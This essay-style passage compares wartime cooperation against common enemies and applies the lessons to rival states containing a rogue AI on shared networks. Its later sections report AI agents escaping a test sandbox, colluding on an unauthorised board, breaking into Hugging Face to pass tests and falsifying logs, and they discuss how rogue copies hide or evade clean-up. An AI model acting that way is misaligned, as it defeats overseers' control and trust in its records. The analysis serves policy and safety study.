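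4. Fighting it does not hand ground to the rival. If B will occupy whatever the enemy loses, A may prefer a weakened enemy to a victorious B.

Wanting the enemy stopped is not enough to make it a common enemy, because A may sincerely want that and still gain by bargaining with the enemy, or by holding back until B has done the hardest part of the fighting. Most enemies meet some of the tests for a common enemy only in part.

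Two air forces over the same town have a reason to avoid colliding whatever they think of the people below, so the tests don't decide whether deconfliction is possible. They help predict how much further the two can cooperate, and for how long.

### Pirates and Islamic State in Syria

The Somali pirates met all four tests. They robbed ships of many countries, including Iran and Taiwan. A shipowner could make a limited separate peace by paying a ransom, but that freed one ship and did not protect the next. Navies gained no territory by chasing pirates off a stretch of ocean. The closest thing to territory they could compete for was prestige, which was at stake when China asked to chair SHADE.

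Islamic State in Syria fits the description of a common enemy less well. The United States and Russia both wanted it destroyed, but Russia's first strikes fell largely on other rebels. Neither government could control the group, although Hamilton described deals that let its fighters leave besieged towns and pushed some of them towards the Americans. Each deal was also a separate truce, limited to one town.

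Islamic State did not meet the territorial test for a common enemy in eastern Syria, because the towns it lost went to either the Russian-backed Assad government or the American-backed SDF. By the autumn of 2017, the two campaigns were racing for the same province. American and Russian officers had to call each other more often to avoid clashes, although the race gave them less reason to help each other win.

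### The Houthi promise

The Houthis, an Iranian-aligned movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea in November 2023. They said they were acting in support of the Palestinians in Gaza. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that one of their missiles sank the bulk carrier Rubymar, which was carrying thousands of tons of fertiliser.

The Houthi attacks on Red Sea shipping did not revive the coalition against Somali pirates, although China sent exports to Europe by this route and Russia sent oil to Asia. Chinese warships had once filled gaps in other navies' patrols near the Bab el-Mandeb strait, but neither China nor Russia joined the naval defence that the United States organised in December 2023. In January 2024 both abstained when the UN Security Council voted to demand that the attacks stop.

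Bloomberg's *Yemen's Houthis Tell China, Russia Their Ships Won't Be Targeted* (21 March 2024) reported that the Houthis had told China and Russia their ships could sail through the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden without being attacked. The assurance followed talks in Oman between Chinese and Russian diplomats and Mohammed Abdel Salam, one of the movement's leading political figures. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, the two countries might in return give the Houthis political support in bodies such as the Security Council.

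Abdel Salam confirmed the assurance to Reuters on the record, according to The Jerusalem Post. The other half of the bargain, political support, is less certain. The Maritime Executive (2024) said that the terms were unknown, treated the political support as Bloomberg's speculation, and noted that this was the second report of such a promise that year. China and Russia had already stayed out for three months, so the promise cannot fully explain their decision, though earlier signals from the Houthis may have influenced them. On the day of the report, the European Union's naval mission said that a French warship had destroyed three Houthi ballistic missiles and a German one had destroyed a seaborne drone.

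The promise did not fully protect Chinese and Russian shipping. On 23 March Houthi forces fired five ballistic missiles at the Huang Pu, a tanker that the regional American command described as Chinese-owned, causing a fire that the crew put out within half an hour. In April a missile damaged the Andromeda Star, a tanker sailing from Russia to India. The attack on the Huang Pu may have been a mistake, because a tanker's owner is often hard to identify. The Andromeda Star was arguably outside the promise, which covered Russian ships but not Russian cargoes. Neither attack led China or Russia to join the American-led defence, apparently because both still preferred an unreliable promise to contributing under American leadership.

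The Houthis clearly fail the separate-peace test. They also fail the test of use, because China and Russia benefited, without having to arm or direct anyone, while American warships spent missiles on attacks that had largely spared Chinese and Russian shipping. With its ships mostly safe, China had much less reason than before to want the attacks stopped, though it still had some, since a war zone on a trade route is bad for everyone's trade.

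The pirates and the Houthis threatened the same waters, and the SHADE meetings continued throughout, so the contrast seems to come more from the difference between the enemies than from the meetings. The Houthis had leaders who could order their men to spare ships flying a particular flag, and they wanted diplomatic backing, which Beijing and Moscow could supply. The pirates had no common leader and no use for a vote at the United Nations. Washington's relations with Beijing and Moscow had also worsened since 2009, which complicates the comparison.

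### Helping the Taliban without telling them

The United States and the Taliban were at war with each other while both fought Islamic State in eastern Afghanistan. The group's Afghan branch appeared in Nangarhar province in 2015 and spread to neighbouring Kunar, where many of its recruits were Taliban commanders who had defected.

The Taliban and the United States had different reasons to want Islamic State's Afghan branch gone. The branch competed with the Taliban and took men and valleys from them. General Frank McKenzie, who led American forces in the region, told Congress in March 2020 that the branch and al-Qaeda were the main threats to the United States from Afghanistan. According to U.S. Central Command's transcript, he said the Taliban had no plans to attack the American homeland.

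In the autumn of 2019, President Trump had put peace talks with the Taliban on hold, and his administration said it was hitting the group harder than ever. At the same time, an American special operations task force in Kunar was using air strikes to help the Taliban advance. The journalist Wesley Morgan learned this from two members of the task force and another defence official. His Washington Post article, reposted as *Pentagon Providing Covert Air Support To The Afghan Taliban* (2020), says the Americans could do this without communicating with the Taliban, by watching the battlefield and listening in.

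Morgan explained the method in CNAS's *Transcript from The Hardest Place* (2021), from a discussion at a Washington research institute. The task force learned what the Taliban needed by using the same tools it had always used to hunt them. If it found out that Taliban fighters would advance up a valley the next morning, American aircraft could destroy an Islamic State machine-gun nest in their path. Members of the team jokingly called themselves the "Taliban air force". They did not talk to the Taliban, and two days after a commander cleared a village with their help, they might target him.

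Defense One's *The US Is Helping the Taliban Fight ISIS, CENTCOM's Top General Says* (2020) quotes a defence official as saying that American forces had also "essentially stopped engaging, in general" Taliban units that were fighting Islamic State. The official insisted that the Americans had not coordinated their strikes with the Taliban. General McKenzie, the head of CENTCOM, told Congress only that the Taliban had received "very limited support".

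Some people suspected that the Americans and the Taliban were in contact. Jason Campbell, the Pentagon's top official for Afghanistan policy until late 2018, told Defense One that the support could be a local non-aggression pact, which a battalion or brigade commander might have made without telling Washington. But Campbell was guessing, and had known of no support while in office. Crikey (2021) quotes a description of "coordinated attacks" in Kunar in 2020, in which the Americans struck from the air and the Taliban went in afterwards. Eavesdropping would produce the same sequence, so it is poor evidence of contact.

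Accounts from the ground suggest the help was crude. *Hit from Many Sides (2)*, Ali and Gharanai's study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, drew on interviews in Kunar over two years and found that American strikes in late October 2019 caused serious casualties among both Islamic State and Taliban fighters. The strikes broke Islamic State's main strength in the province, but the Taliban also pulled back from Dewagal, the valley where it had its main base.

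This seems to conflict with Morgan's account of strikes that cleared the Taliban's path that autumn. The task force may have helped in one valley and not in another, or hit Taliban fighters in error. Ali and Gharanai suggest a third explanation, that the Americans may not have wanted the Taliban to take full control of important positions. If so, the ground test applied within a single air campaign.

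When American strikes resumed in late February 2020, they mainly hit Islamic State and avoided the Taliban. By then Washington and the Taliban were finalizing the agreement they signed in Doha on 29 February, so it is unclear whether the restraint was still tacit. Ali and Gharanai think it may have come from the agreement.

That agreement created the first publicly recorded direct channel between the two militaries. General Austin Miller, the American commander in Afghanistan, used it on 10 April 2020 to discuss reducing violence with Taliban leaders in Doha, according to RFE/RL. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met Taliban representatives through the same channel that December (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2020).

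Direct military contact became much more practical in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul during the American withdrawal. According to an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah (2021), McKenzie met Taliban leaders in Doha and obtained what an American official called a "deconfliction mechanism" for the evacuation from Kabul airport. It was badly needed, because Major General Christopher Donahue landed the next day and found Taliban fighters inside the airport perimeter, including two snipers on a roof, according to Task & Purpose's *Inside the fragile partnership between US troops and Taliban fighters in Kabul*.

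Axios reported in *U.S. relying on Taliban cooperation to complete mission in Kabul* (2021) that President Biden said he did not trust the Taliban, but that it was in their "self-interest" to prevent Islamic State attacks and let the Americans leave. On 26 August an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at a gate at Kabul airport. American and Taliban forces did not fight each other there, but their contacts had not prevented the attack.

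### A signed ceasefire in Kunar

The Afghan government went further than its American allies. In April or May 2019 the governor of Kunar, Abdul Satar Mirzakwal, and the Taliban's shadow governor, Qari Zia ur-Rahman, signed a ceasefire between their forces and agreed to fight Islamic State together. A local elder told Ali and Gharanai about the signing, and other residents saw the shadow governor visiting Mirzakwal's office several times. The two sides were still fighting each other in most other parts of the country.

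The deal opened roads that had been unsafe or closed, some for five years. Each side's men could cross the other's territory, and one local source said the provincial police supplied transport and logistics to Taliban fighters on their way to the front. This was at least coordination, and close to joint operations. The deal survived air strikes by American and Afghan forces in May 2019, some of which may have hit Taliban positions.

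Islamic State also failed the separate-peace test in Afghanistan, because it had kept a truce with the Taliban from October to December 2018. Under the truce, both were to fight only their "joint enemies", meaning Afghan government and foreign forces. Both used the lull to reinforce their front lines, and the truce ended when the Taliban attacked Islamic State in Nangarhar.

The government gained prisoners from the 2019 deal, because most Islamic State fighters preferred to surrender to it rather than to the Taliban. One commander brought in about 110 men that August. But by April 2020 the Taliban held the valleys, and the government could not retake them. Ali and Gharanai concluded that the deal left the government at a disadvantage. Territory was divided more evenly in Nangarhar, where Taliban and government forces attacked Islamic State at about the same time. Ali found in *Hit from Many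 Sides 1* that the government gained most of the lowlands and the Taliban gained the mountains.

### Nationalists and Communists against Japan

China's Nationalists and Communists had been fighting a civil war since 1927. In December 1936 two Nationalist generals seized their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, at Xi'an and held him for two weeks to make him stop fighting the Communists and resist Japan. A ceasefire followed. After Japan launched a full invasion in 1937, the Communists put their troops under the Nationalist army's name. One such force, the New Fourth Army, began with about 10,000 soldiers and took its orders from the Communist Party, though Chiang's government nominally commanded it.

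In late 1940 the Nationalist command ordered Communist forces to move north. On 7 January 1941, about 9,000 men of the Communist New Fourth Army were moving through southern Anhui province when a Nationalist force of some 80,000 surrounded them near Maolin. After six days, about 7,000 of the Communist troops were dead, captured or missing, and the Nationalists had suffered over 2,000 casualties. The Nationalists accused the New Fourth Army of disobeying orders, and the Communists accused the Nationalists of treachery.

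The two parties could communicate directly throughout, because Communist representatives, including Zhou Enlai, worked in Chongqing, the Nationalists' wartime capital, before and after the battle. A liaison office can correct a mistake, but the Nationalists had surrounded the 9,000 men deliberately. As with the Russian shelling near the Euphrates in 2017, knowing where the other side's troops were helped the attacker.

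Japan met the first test of a common enemy, since both the Nationalists and the Communists wanted it driven out. It met the test of separate peace less well, because Wang Jingwei, a senior Nationalist, defected to the Japanese and in 1940 became head of a government they sponsored. It did worst on the ground test. Japanese troops drove Nationalist officials out of whole regions but were too few to hold the countryside, and Communist organisers moved in. Chiang had good reason to fear this, since by 1947 the New Fourth Army had about 290,000 soldiers. Neither party formally ended the united front after the fighting at Maolin, and both kept fighting Japan, but they no longer really cooperated.

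### The cases side by side

| Enemy | Rivals | Both want it stopped | Neither can use it | No separate peace | No ground for the rival | Direct line between the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali pirates | Navies at SHADE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mercury chat, meetings |
| Islamic State in Syria | US and Russia | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Telephone |
| Houthis | US and China | Partly | No | No | Mostly | Mercury chat, meetings |
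| Islamic State in Kunar | US and Taliban | Yes | Partly | No | No | None known before February 2020 |
| Islamic State in Kunar | Afghan government and Taliban | Yes | Partly | No | No | Visits to the governor's office |
| Japan | Nationalists and Communists | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Representatives in Chongqing |

None of the enemies on land passes the ground test, and it is hard to see how one could, because somebody has to hold the territory that a defeated army leaves. The two closest partnerships on land, in Kunar and in China, each did one partner serious harm. American and Russian officers attempted less in Syria, where they drew a boundary and kept calling each other, and their arrangement lasted longer than either partnership.

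### Restraint without words

In tacit restraint, one side decides alone to spare the other, or even help it, because that serves its own war, and it promises nothing. In an agreed arrangement, the two sides have exchanged terms, so each knows what the other has promised and can complain about a breach. The American strikes in Kunar in 2019 were tacit, while the Kunar ceasefire, the Doha channel and the Chinese united front were agreed.

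Tacit restraint lets governments at war avoid signing agreements with an enemy or admitting that they have met one. Campbell told Defense One that American rules on sharing intelligence with foreign forces were extremely tight, even for forces other than the Taliban. The task force in Kunar never had to test those rules because it shared no intelligence.

But while the Americans could listen to the Taliban and adjust, the Taliban had no comparable way of learning what the Americans intended. In May 2019, before the period Morgan describes, American and Afghan strikes in Dewagal hit mostly Islamic State fighters, but the Taliban still broke off their attacks there because of the strikes and settled for a siege.

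A commander can learn little about an enemy's restraint from its behaviour alone, as an example with invented figures shows. A Taliban commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the Americans are sparing units like his. If they are, each American raid nearby has a 5% chance of hitting his men by mistake. If they are not, the chance is 20%. After three raids that miss his men, he should put the chance of restraint at about 63%. If a fourth raid hits them, he should lower it to about 30%. With a phone line between them, an American officer could have told him that the bomb was an error, as American officers in Qatar and Russian officers at Khmeimim could tell each other.

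Open war did not stop enemies from acting against a third party in ways that helped each other, but in these cases enemies at open war had no direct line. The Afghan government and the Taliban stopped shooting at each other in Kunar province before they opened its roads to each other, the American and Taliban militaries got their channel from an agreement to wind down their war, and the Chinese parties had suspended their war. Three cases cannot prove that a direct line is impossible between forces still trying to kill each other in the same place, but none of these forces had one while doing so. Kunar comes closest, because its ceasefire was only local and held while the war went on elsewhere.

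## What would have to be kept apart in shared networks

American drones over Kunar could follow the Taliban's advance closely enough to help it without the two sides communicating. Two hostile states trying to contain a rogue AI on networks they share would see much less of what the other was doing. Each would try to isolate, clean or shut down the machines the AI was using, and would not normally know when the other was working inside the same machines.

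When two militaries' clean-up programs meet on a server, the collision itself kills nobody, but one side can erase what the other was studying, switch off a service that the other's hospitals use, or set off an alarm that a commander mistakes for the start of an attack. The five functions of deconfliction (separation, recognition, notice, live contact and review) would have to prevent these accidents.

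### Dividing up a network

In Syria, altitude and the Euphrates were boundaries that pilots and soldiers could check on an instrument or a map. Officers dividing up a network would have to choose among more artificial boundaries.

| Boundary | What each side would leave alone | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Address range | A block of numerical internet addresses | The AI can move to another block |
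| Cloud account | One customer's rented machines | The AI can open new accounts under false names |
| Named facility | A whole data centre | One building serves many unrelated customers |
| Time window | Everything, during agreed hours | The AI can return to machines already cleaned |

Address ranges are the closest equivalent to a line on a map. Hosting companies hold addresses in blocks, so state A could promise to stay out of one block and state B out of another. But an AI that rents servers can leave a block in minutes, whereas the places Islamic State fought for, such as Deir ez-Zor, stayed on the same side of the river.

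Named facilities are attractive because buildings don't move. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how governments could locate each other's AI hardware. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or the chips themselves could report roughly where they are. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for secret buildings, partly because several data centres can increasingly work as one. Inspections could start immediately, but they need access that states at war would be unlikely to grant. Chips would need better protection against tampering before they could report their location reliably.

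Time windows work well for aircraft, because a jet that has gone home is no danger to the next one, but they work badly against an enemy that copies itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI occupies 1,000 servers and the number of copies doubles every six hours until the servers are full. A cleans 500 of them at midnight on Monday, and B is due to clean the other 500 the following midnight. By 6 a.m. on Tuesday the AI has refilled A's half. B then cleans its half and leaves 500 servers occupied, the same number as after A's turn. A could avoid this by closing whatever weakness let the AI in. Otherwise both states have to clean their halves at the same time, which means coordinating their schedules as well as keeping out of each other's way.

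Hidden copies make it even harder to decide when to relax containment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. Governments that relaxed containment before removing those copies could have to contain the AI again.

### The campaign against Conficker

A group of companies, researchers and internet bodies once divided up a network to fight a common enemy, the Conficker worm. The worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, appeared in November 2008. It entered through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. The worm's unknown author could then send instructions to the infected computers.

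Every day, each infected computer calculated a list of 250 random-looking web addresses and tried them in search of instructions. The author needed to register only one of them in advance. Researchers worked out the calculation and produced the same lists, so the group could take or block every address first.

Registries, the organisations that manage address endings such as .com or .cn, made this possible because each controlled its own ending, so nobody had to reach into another country's systems. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the organisers worried about China but found its authorities quick to agree. Some analysts say the Chinese even took over addresses that already belonged to other people without checking them first.

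The group also collected data from the infected computers when they connected. Most members pooled their data at Georgia Tech, an American university that competing companies accepted as neutral. China kept its own data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict, though the two countries could block the worm's addresses in parallel. American and Russian officers could similarly agree on flight rules but not on sharing targets.

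The author responded with a new version that, from 1 April 2009, generated 50,000 addresses a day under the endings of more than 100 countries. Each infected computer tried 500 of them, so one address the group missed would reach only about 1% of those computers in a day, where before it could have reached all of them. But the group had less than three weeks to persuade all those national registries to cooperate. A few replied that local law forbade what the group was asking, and one accused ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, of threatening it. Most cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked the whole list.

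The worm's author still got through. In March the group accidentally left two addresses unblocked, and more computers picked up the new version, which eventually reached nearly a million. On 8 April the author sent out another version through direct links between infected computers, bypassing the blocked addresses.

The Rendon Group reported that members saw keeping the infected computers out of the malware author's control as their biggest success and not cleaning them as their biggest failure. Millions were still infected in 2010. The difference is probably that blocking addresses required the agreement of about a hundred registries, while cleaning required that of the owners of millions of private computers. The verdict rests on interviews with 15 members, who also commented on the draft, so it may be kinder than an outsider's. Governments contributed little. ICANN (2010) published its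 own review of nearly a year of containment.

### Recognising a clean-up

The people fighting the Conficker worm mostly stayed off the infected machines. A state that wanted to remove an AI from a server would have to get into that server, and a program that erases an AI behaves much like one that sabotages the server, since both take control of the machine and delete files. An analyst who finds the program afterwards can see what it did but not why it was used.

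A could declare its tool in advance by giving B the tool's fingerprint, a short number calculated from the program's file that changes if anyone alters the file. B's analysts could then check any suspicious program against the fingerprint. A could also digitally sign its notices with a key that only A holds, and anyone could check the signature with a matching public key. The signature would show that A sent the notice, though not that the notice was true.

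Neither method would be safe on its own. The rogue AI might capture a copy of A's declared tool on a server A was cleaning and use it to attack B's power grid. B's analysts would recognize its fingerprint and blame A, or do nothing because A had told them the program was harmless. A fingerprint identifies a program but not who is running it, so B would need to treat the tool as hostile wherever A had not given notice of using it.

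Another reason for A to declare nothing is that B could search its own networks for the fingerprint and discover where else A had been using the program. Cyber forces often use the same access for defence, attack and spying, and even people on the same side disagree about which should come first. In 2017 Ash Carter, former US defence secretary, complained that when American cyber forces produced something useful against Islamic State, the intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to stop it because it would hinder their intelligence gathering.

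Automated filters have the same trouble as analysts. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own computers and used it to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events.

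### Whether to warn the owners

In 2016 the American government argued internally over notifying foreign countries, although most of the countries concerned were not enemies. That May it set up a military task force, Joint Task Force Ares, to attack Islamic State's computers and phones. Its orders were to coordinate and deconflict with friendly forces and intelligence bodies, but they put no limit on where in the world it could pursue the group's networks, according to *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle 2018).

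In Operation Glowing Symphony, American personnel used stolen passwords to enter the accounts Islamic State used for propaganda. They deleted files, including battlefield video, and changed the passwords to lock the owners out. The hosting sites were in 35 countries, many of them American allies, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*, which drew on Washington Post reporting.

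Officials debated in the White House whether to warn those countries. According to SC Magazine, an ally that learned of the deletions afterwards might stop helping with cyber investigations, but every extra government told beforehand made a leak to Islamic State more likely. At least one American agency filed a formal objection to the operation. The substance of the objection is still secret, but the disagreements reached senior officials and delayed the start, according to *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*.

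The government apparently warned some countries. Censors blacked out nearly all of the notification plan, dated 4 November 2016, but left a mention of Israeli and Dutch contacts at the foot of each page. Under a checklist from three days later, staff had to update Cyber Command every six hours, with separate arrangements if members of the operation disagreed or another part of the military called for a halt.

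English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly at about the time the operation began and did not recover in the following months. Martelle treats this only as a correlation. If the operation did cause the fall, that is some evidence that a state can act successfully on foreign servers with little notice. But Islamic State's propagandists could not watch the whole network for signs of the next raid, and the servers' owners were not at war with the United States.

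Separate operations can also overlap within one country. In the autumn of 2020, US Cyber Command and Microsoft each tried to disrupt TrickBot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware. Cyber Command reportedly sent the computers false instructions that cut them off from their controllers, while Microsoft obtained an American court order to disable the controlling servers. If either had been watching the computers to find more servers, the other's operation could have accidentally cut off that source of information.

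### Who had to be on the telephone

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best recent measure of how many parties an AI incident can involve. It began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents (copies of the models working on their own) reached the internet from 8 July 2026 and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for ways to pass the tests.

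OpenAI let two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

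For a week the two companies did not know they were dealing with the same event. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own systems. The following day they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Investigators at Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name. A short list of stolen keys was enough to connect the cases without either company opening its whole investigation to the other.

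Several other companies had to help. JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, worked with OpenAI on repairs. The agents had stored stolen material in a customer's account at a company that OpenAI does not name, and had worked through another customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. All of these companies were willing to talk, but connecting the two cases still took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face. By then the attack had wound down, largely because many of the agents had stopped on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

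These agents fell short of a rogue AI because they ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI reported shutting down the whole family of models by 23 July, but then found one more version running on 29 July. A hostile state searching for copies in a third country would know much less about where to look.

### What counts as a near miss

A workable definition of a near miss in shared networks would be any occasion when one side's containment work, or the AI itself, reached something the other side relied on, and chance or a late check prevented serious harm. For example, researchers noticed that computers infected with the Conficker worm, possibly millions of them, would try to contact an address belonging to Southwest Airlines on 13 March 2009, which could have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected the address in time.

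Near misses are useful only if somebody recognises them. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

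Reviewing an incident also requires a record that both sides believe. American and Russian officers could compare radar tracks. In the Hugging Face case, some agents worked on falsifying the logs of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Two hostile states comparing logs would each have to consider whether the other state or the AI had forged them.

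### Two clean-ups in one data centre

In a hypothetical case, states A and B are at war, and a rogue AI has rented 60 servers under false names from a hosting company in C, a neutral country. A's cyber force has found 40 of them and B's has found 45. Thirty are on both lists, so between them they have found 55, and neither has found the other five.

A year ago, long before the AI appeared, B's spies broke into the hosting company to read A's diplomatic mail. They now use the same access to watch the AI, and they want two more days to learn where its copies send their messages.

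At 2 a.m. A's force wipes the 40 servers it knows about, destroying the evidence on 30 of the servers B was watching. Twenty copies survive, and they now have reason to move. If both states had wiped every server they knew about at the same hour, only five copies would have survived.

B's duty officer sees 30 servers go blank within minutes, along with the monitoring software that B had hidden there. The same hosting company keeps the records of a shipping firm that supplies B's army. The officer cannot tell whether A is hunting the AI or about to disrupt those supplies, and in wartime will probably assume an attack.

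B could ask A for an explanation only by admitting that it had been inside a neutral country's company for a year. Likewise, if A had sent B its list of 40 servers beforehand, it would have revealed that it could get into them, and B's specialists might have worked out how.

A could instead have asked the hosting company to disconnect the servers, which would not have required secret access. The company could also have kept copies for both sides to study. But its staff might have alerted the AI, which was its customer, and C's government might have refused to help one side in a war.

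A minimal notice from A to B would need to include:

1. The block of addresses or the data centre where A will act.
2. The start and end times.
3. The effect, whether disconnecting machines, copying them or erasing them.
4. The fingerprint of A's program, with an assurance that A will not use it outside that place and time.
5. A reference number and a way to reply, so that B can ask A to wait without explaining why.

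B's main concern is what its reply reveals. If B asks A to wait 48 hours, A learns that B has some interest in that location, but not that B is watching 30 servers or how. A can leave out how it found the AI and how it will get in, as American officers in Qatar withheld the details of their strikes.

However, a notice about servers reveals more than one about flights, because a server's address is the target. A could instead name a block of 4,096 addresses that contains its 40 target servers, so that any one address has only about a 1% chance of being a target. B would then have to leave the whole block alone until A had finished, including copies of the AI that only B knows about.

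The AI might also read the notice. Some members of the Conficker group feared that the worm's author was following their mailing list, which had at least 300 people on it by late March 2009. A warning sent days ahead would give B time to object, but it would also give an eavesdropping AI time to leave. A would have to send the warning outside the shared networks, and probably only hours ahead.

### The cost of acting alone

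Either state might decide that notices were not worth the trouble. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research institute RAND, considers what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering even a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, but the pulse could badly damage power grids. He writes that without prior communication and credible signals of intent, the detonations would "look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and other nuclear powers might respond in kind.

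Shutting down the internet would be less likely to start a nuclear war, but it would be very hard for one government to do. Most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States. The US government has more influence over the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the country. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A shutdown would also contain the AI without removing it, and the people trying to remove it would have to work together without the internet.

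Vermeer's last option is to release other AI systems, either to crowd the rogue AI out of computing resources or to hunt it down and delete it. He thinks this is more likely to work than his other options, though still speculative. An AI independent enough to hunt down the rogue one might also escape human control. Both kinds of system would have to spread into other people's machines to work. A hostile state that found one in its networks would have good reason to treat it as a weapon, even if its makers had released it in good faith.

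Vermeer's study does not show that acting alone always fails, because it leaves out local measures, such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, that a government can take on its own territory without consulting anyone. If the AI has copies abroad, Gruetzemacher writes, governments would have to coordinate or violate other countries' sovereignty. Vermeer recommends planning with partners before any crisis, because an emergency would leave no time for lengthy coordination from scratch.

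## Whether rivals would agree that the AI is the enemy

Vermeer's advice to plan with partners before a crisis works only if the partners still want the same thing once it starts. Two hostile governments might not. Either could blame the other for the damage to its networks, or see a chance to profit from it. The argument that both would treat the AI as the enemy needs four premises:

1. Both states learn that an AI is acting on its own.
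2. Both believe it, instead of taking it for the other's cover story.
3. Both would rather stop the AI than exploit it.
4. Both would rather stop it than use the time to gain on each other.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a state that suspects its rival of launching the attack will also be more willing to take advantage of it.

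### Learning that a machine is responsible

A government can nearly use force because of an AI's mistake without knowing that an AI made it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American commanders received a false intelligence report, produced using AI, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, September 2026).

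An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to write this up in the military's usual report format. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the error and stopped the operation.

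One of CNN's four anonymous sources said that the false report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives the safer estimate that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. It also notes that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before.

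The chatbot was not a rogue AI, since it only answered a question and people made every decision that followed. But the commanders did not learn until just before the boarding that a machine had identified the cargo, partly because the report looked like any other. A rogue AI with access to a government's files could cause the same kind of crisis deliberately.

Beijing may not have known about the episode. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?", 2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to be aware of it when asked. The commentary links the episode to the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on later that month, though neither government has made that connection. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have had to rely on Washington to explain that a chatbot was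 to blame, with American troops already on the ship.

The state where a rogue AI escaped would probably know first, but it might keep quiet for fear of embarrassment, or of an attack by its rival while its networks were in trouble. Huxiu points out that inspectors and satellites can count nuclear warheads, whereas outsiders must rely on the party that had an AI accident to say how serious it was. A serious incident could also go unnoticed among many small ones. The same commentary cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 1,664 cases of AI slipping out of control by 9 August 2026, most of which did no real harm.

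Secrecy becomes much harder once the AI spreads through shared networks, because each state then finds copies on its own machines and can examine them. Hugging Face discovered and announced its break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. Both states would therefore probably learn that something was wrong, but one might know the cause days or weeks earlier, while the other was under attack without knowing by whom.

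### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

RAND has put American officials and analysts in that position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players, who took the parts of the president's senior national security advisers, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor.

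In the first of two turns, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had disrupted driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An invented intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide but could not establish who was behind them. The players had to decide what to recommend to the president.

The second turn was set a week later. The organisers now told the players that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

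What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed, and China had a different place in each response.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
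| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

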